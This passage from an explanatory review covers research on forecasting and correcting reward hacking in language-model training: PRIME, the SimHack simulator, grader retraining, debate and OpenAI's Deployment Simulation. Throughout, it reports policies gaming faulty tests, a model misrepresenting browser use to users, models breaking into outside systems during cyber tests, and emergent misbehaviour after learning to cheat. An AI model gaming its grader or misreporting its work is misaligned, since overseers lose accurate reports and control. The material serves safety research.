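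### When a better reward only hides the problem

The researchers also switched one copy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy to the gold reward at step 180, when about 40% of its answers were hacks. The copy's hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but its PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they switched it back to the faulty tests, and hacking returned to the onset level in 22 steps.

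Beigi and colleagues compare those 22 steps with the 164 steps that onset took the first time, and report a 7.5-fold acceleration. This comparison overstates the speedup, because the 22 steps start from a policy that already hacks 3% of the time. In the original training, the hack rate rose mostly in the last sixty steps, so it may also have gone from 3% to 25% in a few dozen steps. Even so, a developer who saw the rate drop to 3% could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

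When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, the hacking moved to the remaining one, which accounted for 85–91% of all hacks. The rise in the policy's exploit-reasoning score for that loophole came 12 to 17 steps before the rise in hacks, a much shorter warning than the first time.

For 80 steps, the copy trained on gold reward had a high PRIME score but almost never hacked. The score also stayed high in a copy trained after the researchers closed all three loopholes. A high score shows that the policy can recognise and explain an exploit, but it predicts hacking only if the grader still rewards that exploit.

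The score may also miss the first hacks, so it is a warning only of frequent hacking. In one example, the policy returned an object that compares as equal to everything at step 40 and called this a correct solution. By step 140, it wrote that the object did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it. As in EleutherAI's experiment, exploitation started before the policy showed any understanding of it.

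### Simulating a run before it starts

Reasoning interpolation and PRIME need checkpoints from the run they are forecasting. SimHack makes its forecast before the run begins, using answers from the starting policy, records of runs that used less compute, and the planned *recipe*, which covers the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt.

The main experiment uses 992 programming problems that mention a test function, run_tests(), without showing it. A policy can write its own version that passes any code, and the grader accepts the result. Code earns a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the policy's own.

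SimHack does not model the network's parameters. For each prompt, it keeps track of the probability that the policy will give a correct answer, a hack or anything else. The simulation runs as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 answers to each prompt from the starting policy to estimate these probabilities.
2. Take the prompts that the recipe schedules for the next step, and draw the planned number of simulated answers from the current probabilities.
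3. Turn each answer's reward into a training signal in the same way as GRPO, by subtracting the average reward for that prompt and dividing by the standard deviation.
4. Use the signals to update the probabilities for all prompts, including those not in the batch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the planned run, then simulate the whole run again, for a total of 100 simulated runs.

For the update, each prompt has two running totals, Δ_correct and Δ_hack, which both start at zero. Leaving out a smoothing term, the rule for each of them is

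Δ_new = Δ + η·(A·Δ + b)

Here η follows the learning rate, A strengthens or weakens earlier changes, and b adds new ones. Both A and b depend on the latest batch. SimHack learns how strongly a success on one prompt affects every other prompt, so a hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on prompts the policy has not yet seen in the run.

The new probabilities come from multiplying the starting probability of a correct answer by exp(Δ_correct) and that of a hack by exp(Δ_hack), leaving that of anything else unchanged, and rescaling all three to sum to 1. Suppose the starting policy answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time and hacks 1% of the time. If Δ_correct reaches 1 and Δ_hack reaches 4, correct answers and hacks will each make up about 29% of the policy's responses.

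The standardised signal in step 3 gives hacks an advantage on hard problems. If one of 16 answers is a hack and the other 15 compile but fail, the hack's signal is nearly 4. If three of those 15 are correct instead, they earn the same reward as the hack, and the hack's signal drops to about 1.7.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs of Qwen3-0.6B, all with one recipe, by adjusting it until its probabilities matched the observed answers at each step. They then froze it and forecast runs of the larger Qwen3-4B under eight new recipes, which differed in prompt order, learning rate and number of answers per prompt. They compared the forecast for each recipe with 10 real runs.

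SimHack's forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, and its ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking. For comparison, Deng and colleagues used five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five, which gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Onset therefore varies a lot by chance between runs of the same recipe.

SimHack's average error includes a zero for the recipe with the low learning rate, as does the average for the real runs. Most likely hacking never reached half of the answers in those runs, in which case the study records the last step as the onset. Over the other seven recipes, SimHack's average error is 12.9%. SimHack was also barely better than five real runs at predicting the 20th percentile of onset, the step by which a fifth of runs have started hacking. A cautious developer would care more about this percentile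 than about the median.

The 10 small runs took about 133 GPU hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model, so the simulator starts to save compute after a few recipes. But estimating the starting probabilities also takes a lot of compute. Drawing 1,024 answers to each of 992 prompts produces about a million answers, roughly as many as 20 ordinary runs of the larger model generate. Developers can reuse the probabilities only for recipes that begin with the same policy.

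### Why the starting hack rate did not settle the onset

Onset varied widely across the eight recipes, even though all of them began with the same policy. A forecast based only on how often that policy hacks would have given the same onset for all eight. Deng and colleagues also found a starting policy that hacked more than another but took longer to reach onset.

Sampling more answers per prompt gives a rare hack more chances to appear and earn a reward. If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the hack, the chance that at least one does is 1.6% with 16 answers and 6.2% with 64. In real runs, policies trained with more answers per prompt tended to start exploiting the grader sooner.

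The order of the prompts also affects when exploitation begins. It began earlier when training started with easy problems, a common practice, than with many of the other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in the run, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. The arithmetic of the training signal above fits that explanation.

This is consistent with the finding by Lyu and colleagues that the first exploit to spread was the one with the highest product of frequency and acceptance rate. They compared types of exploit within a run, where the recipe is the same for all of them. Starting frequency can therefore be a good predictor of which exploit will spread first, even if it is a poor predictor of when that will happen.

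The forecasts were accurate enough to improve a training recipe. Deng and colleagues designed new prompt orders by hand, picked four that the simulator rated well, and trained with them. Exploitation began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary prompt orders, and the share of correct answers before it began was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The loophole remained open throughout, so a better order delays exploitation but does not make a long run safe.

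The simulator learns separate values for each prompt, so it can only forecast runs that use the same prompts as the reference runs. The main results are for one loophole. A second, in which the policy hard-codes the answers to visible examples, serves mainly as an illustration. Fitting the simulator also requires records of which answers were hacks. Deng and colleagues could label every answer with the help of the real tests, but those records don't exist where nobody can detect the hacks reliably.

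### Has training taught the policy to please the grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure a more general tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure it, they fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers one thing and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership.

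They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to break a promise to its supervisor to finish a task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's influence on coding style also tended to grow over the run, averaged over 14 evaluations.

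*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a course project that tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. One o3 run and one attempt on Olmo are too few to show how general it is. The difference could come from the amount and kind of reinforcement learning, or from the method, since Højmark and colleagues found that models in some settings seldom recalled what the documents had taught them.

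Reward-seeking also doesn't predict any particular exploit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, points out that a model can develop a habit of skipping difficult tests without reasoning about how it earns reward. A reward-seeking model, meanwhile, may behave well as long as its grader is accurate.

### What each forecast needs to know about the exploit

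| Method | What it forecasts | What the tester must know about the exploit | When it can be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning interpolation | Which exploits will become common | Working examples of each one | After the first few checkpoints |
| PRIME score | How soon hacking will become common, and how common over the next few dozen steps | Finished solutions that use it | During the run |
| SimHack | When hacking will reach half of all answers | How to detect it, with records of runs in which it spread | Before the run |
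| Contrastive documents | No specific exploit, only how far the policy follows the grader | Nothing | At any checkpoint |

Covariance forecasts also work only for traits that someone has already named, whereas extrapolated sampling can reveal an unnamed exploit once training has begun to favour it.

An adversarial search for faults in the grader could supply the missing examples. A tester could use the resulting answers to train a donor or write PRIME questions, then track those exploits during the run. None of these studies tried this, and all three forecasts of hacking started from exploits that the researchers already understood.

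The donor would never have learned an unknown exploit, and the PRIME questions would not cover it. SimHack would count it as "anything else", a category it never uses in its updates, so it could forecast a low hack rate throughout a run even as the policy exploited the grader more and more.

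## Testing ahead or retraining the grader as the policy changes

The methods so far are meant to show how well a grader will judge answers that the policy does not give yet. A developer could instead wait for those answers to appear. Every few hundred steps, people would judge a sample of the current policy's answers, the developer would retrain the grader on their judgements, and training would continue. If this keeps the grader accurate on the policy's current answers, nobody needs to forecast which exploit will come next.

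This is the main objection to testing ahead, and it is a good one. It rests on three premises:

1. Someone can judge the new answers correctly.
2. The policy's mistakes before the next correction are cheap and reversible.
3. Once the developer corrects the grader, nothing the policy learned from the faulty one remains.

Retraining also has to settle down. Each new grader changes the policy, which changes the answers, which may call for another grader.

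### When a model changes the data it meets

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of models that influence what they predict. In its example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the new outcomes, it sets new rates, and the outcomes change again.

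Write θ for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that result from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a data point z. For a grader, D(θ) would be the answers a policy gives after training on that grader, along with correct judgements of them, and ℓ would measure the grader's error. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ)]

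A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data it brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

In a very simple case, the model predicts a single number θ, and the outcomes then average 1 + εθ. The constant ε is the strength of the feedback. Under squared error the best prediction is the average outcome, so each round of retraining gives

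θ(t+1) = 1 + εθ(t)

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.998 |
| ε = 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | 7.44 | 26.0 |

At ε = 0.5, the predictions settle at 2, which is stable because predicting 2 produces outcomes that average 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Each round of retraining halves the remaining distance. At ε = 1.2, the stable point is −5, but each round multiplies the distance from it by 1.2, so retraining moves away unless it starts exactly there.

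Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least some amount γ in every direction. It must also be smooth, so that its gradient changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data. Finally, the data must not be too sensitive to the model. If the parameters move by some distance, the data distribution may move by at most ε times that distance. Retraining then converges to a single stable point whenever

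ε < γ/β

In the one-number example, γ and β are equal, so the limit is ε = 1. If any one of the three conditions fails, retraining never converges in some cases.

In one of their examples, the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A grader could get into a similar cycle. If it penalises a fault so effectively that the fault disappears from the policy's answers, the next round of judgements will contain no examples of it. The retrained grader then no longer penalises it, and the fault returns.

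Keeping the old data can help with this. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining converges for a broader class of problems if it also uses data from earlier rounds. Suppose outcomes average 1 − 1.2θ, so a higher prediction lowers them. Retraining on only the latest data gives predictions of 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49, which swing more and more widely. Weighting all past rounds equally gives 0, 1, 0.4, 0.44 and 0.448, which approach the stable point at about 0.455. But pooling doesn't stop the runaway case in the table. When outcomes average 1 + 1.2θ, the predictions still grow without limit, only more slowly.

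### A stable grader can still be a bad one

The stable and optimal predictions are the same in the one-number example, but they can differ. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. θ is μ/(1 − ε) in the stable model and μ/(1 − 2ε) in the optimal one.

With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable θ is 0.25 and the optimal θ is 0.33. When X is 1, the stable model predicts heads 75% of the time, which matches how often the coin lands heads. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because its predictions make the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

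Performative risk is a worrying objective for graders because it measures the grader's error, which the grader can reduce by making the policy's answers easier to grade. A grader that pushes the policy towards one-line answers may be stable and very accurate while the policy becomes useless.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the feedback is weak and the loss changes slowly with the data. When those conditions don't hold, a stable model can be very poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk when ε is between half the convergence limit and that limit.

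### What nobody has shown for language models

Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition. Swapping two hidden units changes a network's parameters but not its predictions, so no single set of parameters is best. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees nothing if any of its conditions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves a different convergence result that does not require convexity in the parameters. It assumes that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits graders better, because only their scores affect the policy's training. Nobody seems to have shown that a real reward model and policy meet the conditions of either result.

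No one seems to have measured how sensitive a real policy is to its grader, but the sensitivity could be high when optimisation is strong. In the three-answer example, if retraining the grader lowers the exploit's score from 3.7 to 2.7, the exploit's share of the tilted policy falls from 87% to 11% at β = 0.25, but only from 0.18% to 0.07% at β = 1. The feedback between grader and policy therefore depends on the strength of the KL penalty, and a retraining schedule that settles down under a strong penalty might not do so under a weak one.

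The guarantee is even weaker when each round has a finite number of judgements. The limit on ε is halved, and the number of samples the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data. Text data has a very large number of dimensions.

The theory also assumes that the three premises hold. It assumes that correct outcomes are available for retraining, and it ignores losses in the rounds before convergence. It also requires that using the same model always lead to the same data. A policy that continues from its last checkpoint violates this requirement because its answers depend on every grader it has trained on. Restarting the policy from the same point each round comes much closer to meeting it.

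### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, directly tested retraining the reward model as the policy changes. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a "gold" reward model with 7 billion stood in for human judges. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model picked the better answer to each, and the researchers trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. Every 300 steps, they compared proxy and gold rewards on the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen prompts.

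Retraining clearly helped. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed to below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distances, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was smaller. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version tested. In each round, the proxy's scores began to diverge from the gold scores again once the policy had moved well beyond the answers in the latest data.

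Pooling the judgements from all rounds worked best, as the theory would suggest. Pooling also gives the last proxy four times as many comparisons, which by itself reduces overoptimisation. But graders trained only on the newest 1,000 prompts also beat the first-round grader by a wide margin, so the fresh answers must have helped too. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was not clearly better than using the latest one.

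Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. They improved steadily when Wolf and colleagues started each round from the original policy. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with mean gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the old and new policies worked better on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. The models were very small by current standards, and starting partway worked noticeably better with the larger of the two reward models.

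### Retraining without new judgements

Fresh human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so several groups have tried to update the grader without them. Ackermann and colleagues reweighted old comparisons. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a method called R2M, which updates the reward model after every training step.

R2M gives the reward model the policy's *hidden states*, the internal activations that the policy computes as it processes an answer. A small attention module combines these with the reward model's own representation of the text, and the hidden states' influence grows over the run. For each prompt, R2M labels the highest-scoring answer the winner and the lowest-scoring answer the loser, then trains the attention module and the final scoring layer on that pair. It also pushes the scores of answers to the same prompt further apart. The rest of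 the reward model stays frozen, so the updates add little compute.

The table gives win rates in percent, with the chat results corrected for length. RLOO is a policy gradient method similar to GRPO.

| Reward model during RLOO training | Qwen2.5 3B, chat | Llama 3 8B, chat | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
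| R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. This tests the grader directly, but on a fixed set of comparisons rather than the trained policy's own answers.

The labels are the bigger problem. If the exploit in the three-answer example turns up in a group, it gets the highest score, R2M labels it the winner, and the update reinforces the reward model's mistake. The hidden states may add useful information, but nothing in the loop can correct the reward model when it gives a worthless answer a high score. In the middle row of the table, updating on self-made labels lowered the summariser's result by more than eight points. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes from related work that a model's self-generated signals often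 fail to produce a reliable grader without outside human preference data.

A second model can supply some of that outside information. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model fixed and change the rest of the reward during the run. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one written penalty at a time. A smaller model then checks every answer against the current list, and each match lowers the reward by half a point. The system drops a penalty once no sampled answer triggers it.

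They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on counselling conversations and on short stories. When they used the reward model alone, the score it gave kept rising while results on outside benchmarks fell. Adding the changing penalties made this decline much smaller but did not eliminate it. The counselling score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 late in the run with the reward model alone, compared with a peak of 3.92 and a late average of 3.84 with the penalties. For stories, the late average was 56.0 with the reward model alone and 60.8 with the penalties.

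Such corrections can be narrow. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic". With penalties, "Okay" spread just as fast until a penalty named it explicitly. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered, but this did not prevent reward hacking, and the changing penalties still improved results afterwards. Bukharin and colleagues had more success retraining on an adversary's answers, which kept the policy above its starting quality for longer.

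### Judging a policy that is better than its judge

Testing ahead or retraining the grader helps little if the new judgements are wrong. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the judge was correct by definition and much larger than the policy. When developers use people or an older model to supervise a stronger one, the judge will often be less capable than the policy and make mistakes.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied that case at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the policy soon exceeded that rate. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share that accepted it. The researchers used the correct answers only to check the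 judge, so they could measure its accuracy on the policy's current solutions throughout training.

The judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with whether the solutions were correct. The policy was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy eventually dropped while its reward kept rising. The judge was already grading every new answer as the policy produced it. Collecting its judgements more often and retraining a reward model on them would have passed on the same errors.

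In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong, and earned reward when the judge agreed. The judge's correlation with the truth held up for much longer, and the policy reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when trained on the true answers. Gentler training may explain some of the stability, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions, but it is less likely to explain the higher peak.

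In early debate runs without a cap on critique length, the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text. Caps of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room for a good explanation. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such limits.

A critic must also have knowledge that the judge lacks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models label stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. They compared debate with a version in which only the model that wrote the answer argued for it. They scored the labels by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Under their main prompts, debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no significant difference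 in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. With only five pairings, it is a hypothesis that these differences explain the successes, but a developer can test it before training by measuring whether the critic is more accurate than the judge on a few hundred problems with known answers.

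Results for human judges are more encouraging, though their accuracy started low. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after the debate. When a single model argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

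Labels from a judge who is right 58% of the time can still train a good reward model if the errors are random, but not if the judge errs because the false answers are more persuasive. Each round of retraining would then reinforce the same mistake, and the grader would eventually stop changing while still being wrong.

Testing ahead has the same weakness, since it also depends on correct judgements. A tester can avoid this by using answers deliberately generated to be bad, such as those from Pathmanathan and Huang's policy trained on reversed preferences. Fresh answers from an honest attempt at the task aren't labelled good or bad in advance, so someone still has to judge them.

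### Mistakes before the next correction

Retraining the grader always comes late, because the policy has to make a mistake before anyone can judge it. The approach therefore works only if the mistakes made between retrainings do little harm.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has defined this condition precisely. A setting is *low-stakes* if only the average over a long period matters much, not any small number of decisions. Suppose a system makes T decisions, a single decision can change the total outcome by at most ρ, and k decisions pass before training can take any one of them into account. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to the order of ρk√T. The average loss per decision is then about ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. Ignoring a constant factor, with ρ = 1 and k = 100, the average loss is 0.1 after a million decisions and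 0.01 after 100 million.

Retraining the grader as the policy changes is attractive because distribution shift no longer needs separate treatment. When the inputs or the policy change, the system does badly for a while, the developer trains on the new data, and the extra loss from adapting is small compared with everything else. Bounds on this extra loss can be proved for convex losses, and it is reasonable, though unproven, to expect them to hold for neural networks.

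The argument does not cover two of the difficulties. It assumes the reward is correct on the new data, so it doesn't help when the judge can't recognise a bad answer. Low stakes for each decision also don't make the system safe overall, because it could do great damage in thousands of small steps if people understood none of them. The bound also becomes useless when a single decision can cause a very large loss. If ρ is a million instead of 1 in the example above, the allowed average loss after 100 million decisions is 10,000 per decision.

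Chat answers that no user reads during a training run carry very low stakes, because the developer can discard them and go back to an earlier checkpoint. The stakes are higher for agents that run commands. In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and reported that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The case counts against relying on later correction, because the new tests came after the intrusions, but it is hardly a success for testing ahead either, since the earlier audits gave no warning of this severity.

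### What the policy keeps after a correction

Even if a mistake does no harm when it happens, training on it may change the policy in ways that a better grader won't reverse. Wolf and colleagues' continued policies are one example. Another is the policy described earlier that stopped hacking under the gold reward but kept its high PRIME score, then soon relapsed when the faulty tests returned.

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour that the grader never scored. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. If this result generalises, a developer who repairs the grader's tests afterwards fixes only the behaviour that those tests measure.

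The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models of various sizes. In one version, they described three cheats in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents that mentioned the cheats. Then they ran reinforcement learning on programming problems and gave the models six tests of misbehaviour.

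Most models learned to cheat, although the GPT-OSS models did not do so from documents alone. The wider misbehaviour was uneven. Among the Olmo models trained on documents, the average rate over the six tests was between 5.7% and 12.8%. The model with the 12.8% average had a rate of 65% on one test, Frame Colleague, which accounted for most of that average. Some of the misbehaviour had causes other than learning to cheat. For two of the four models, training on the documents raised the rate before any reinforcement learning, and the rate also drifted upward in one comparison model that had no chance to cheat.

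In work on reward auditing, Beigi and colleagues found a smaller sign of the same thing. A policy trained to game code tests also became more sycophantic, although nothing had rewarded it for that. Together, these results make it plausible that faulty rewards have side effects, at least in some models. The objection depends on whether further training on a corrected grader would remove those side effects, and the results don't settle that.

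A developer can instead restart from a checkpoint saved before the fault. This throws away the useful training since then and requires knowing when the fault began. Exploits can be present at rates well below 1% long before they become common, as they were in EleutherAI's early checkpoints. A forecast of even roughly when the fault begins would make it much easier to choose the right checkpoint.

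### A forecast checked against real use

The best way to check whether testing ahead works is to write down a forecast and compare it with what happens. OpenAI has done this for its releases. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a method called Deployment Simulation, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes it in detail.

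The method takes recent conversations between users and the current model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders measure how often these replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. These rates are the forecasts for real traffic, where the same graders measure misbehaviour after release. The study covered about 1.3 million de-identified conversations with four GPT-5-series models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

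The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The new method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a comparison was possible. Forecasts based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in 7 of the 13. With so few cases, the new method's true accuracy on changes of this size could be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%. Across all tracked categories, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

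For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well overall as Deployment Simulation. Deployment Simulation was closer in only 11 of 20 categories. Many rates were similar for the two models. Deployment Simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts matter most for categories that change, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

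The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. However, an audit of simulated conversations for GPT-5.1, the model in which this behaviour first appeared, would have found it before release.

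To see where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with GPT-5.4's own conversations after its release. Any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulated and real environments, for example in how tools responded. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly simulated environment, the worst error from using the previous model's conversations would have been about 2.5-fold.

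That is reassuring about the method's main assumption, that the contexts stay the same. This assumption holds fairly well between successive versions of a similar product, but a model with new abilities may attract different users and requests, which old conversations can't represent. The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, so the earlier turns still come from the old model. It can't measure anything rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages.

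The method has a different gap when used to test a grader. It forecasts a finished model's behaviour on old prompts and relies on the graders to count misbehaviour correctly. The same graders produce the forecast and check it, so any kind of deception they miss will be absent from both figures and the forecast will still look accurate.

A developer who retrains a grader in rounds could use the same design without this gap. Before each round, the developer would record a forecast of the grader's errors on the next policy's answers, using best-of-n, extrapolation or a search. People have to judge those answers for the retraining anyway, so the developer could check the forecast against their judgements with almost no extra work. After a few rounds, the developer would know which forecasting methods to trust and could retrain when one of those predicts too many errors, instead of at fixed intervals.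 No published study seems to have tried this.
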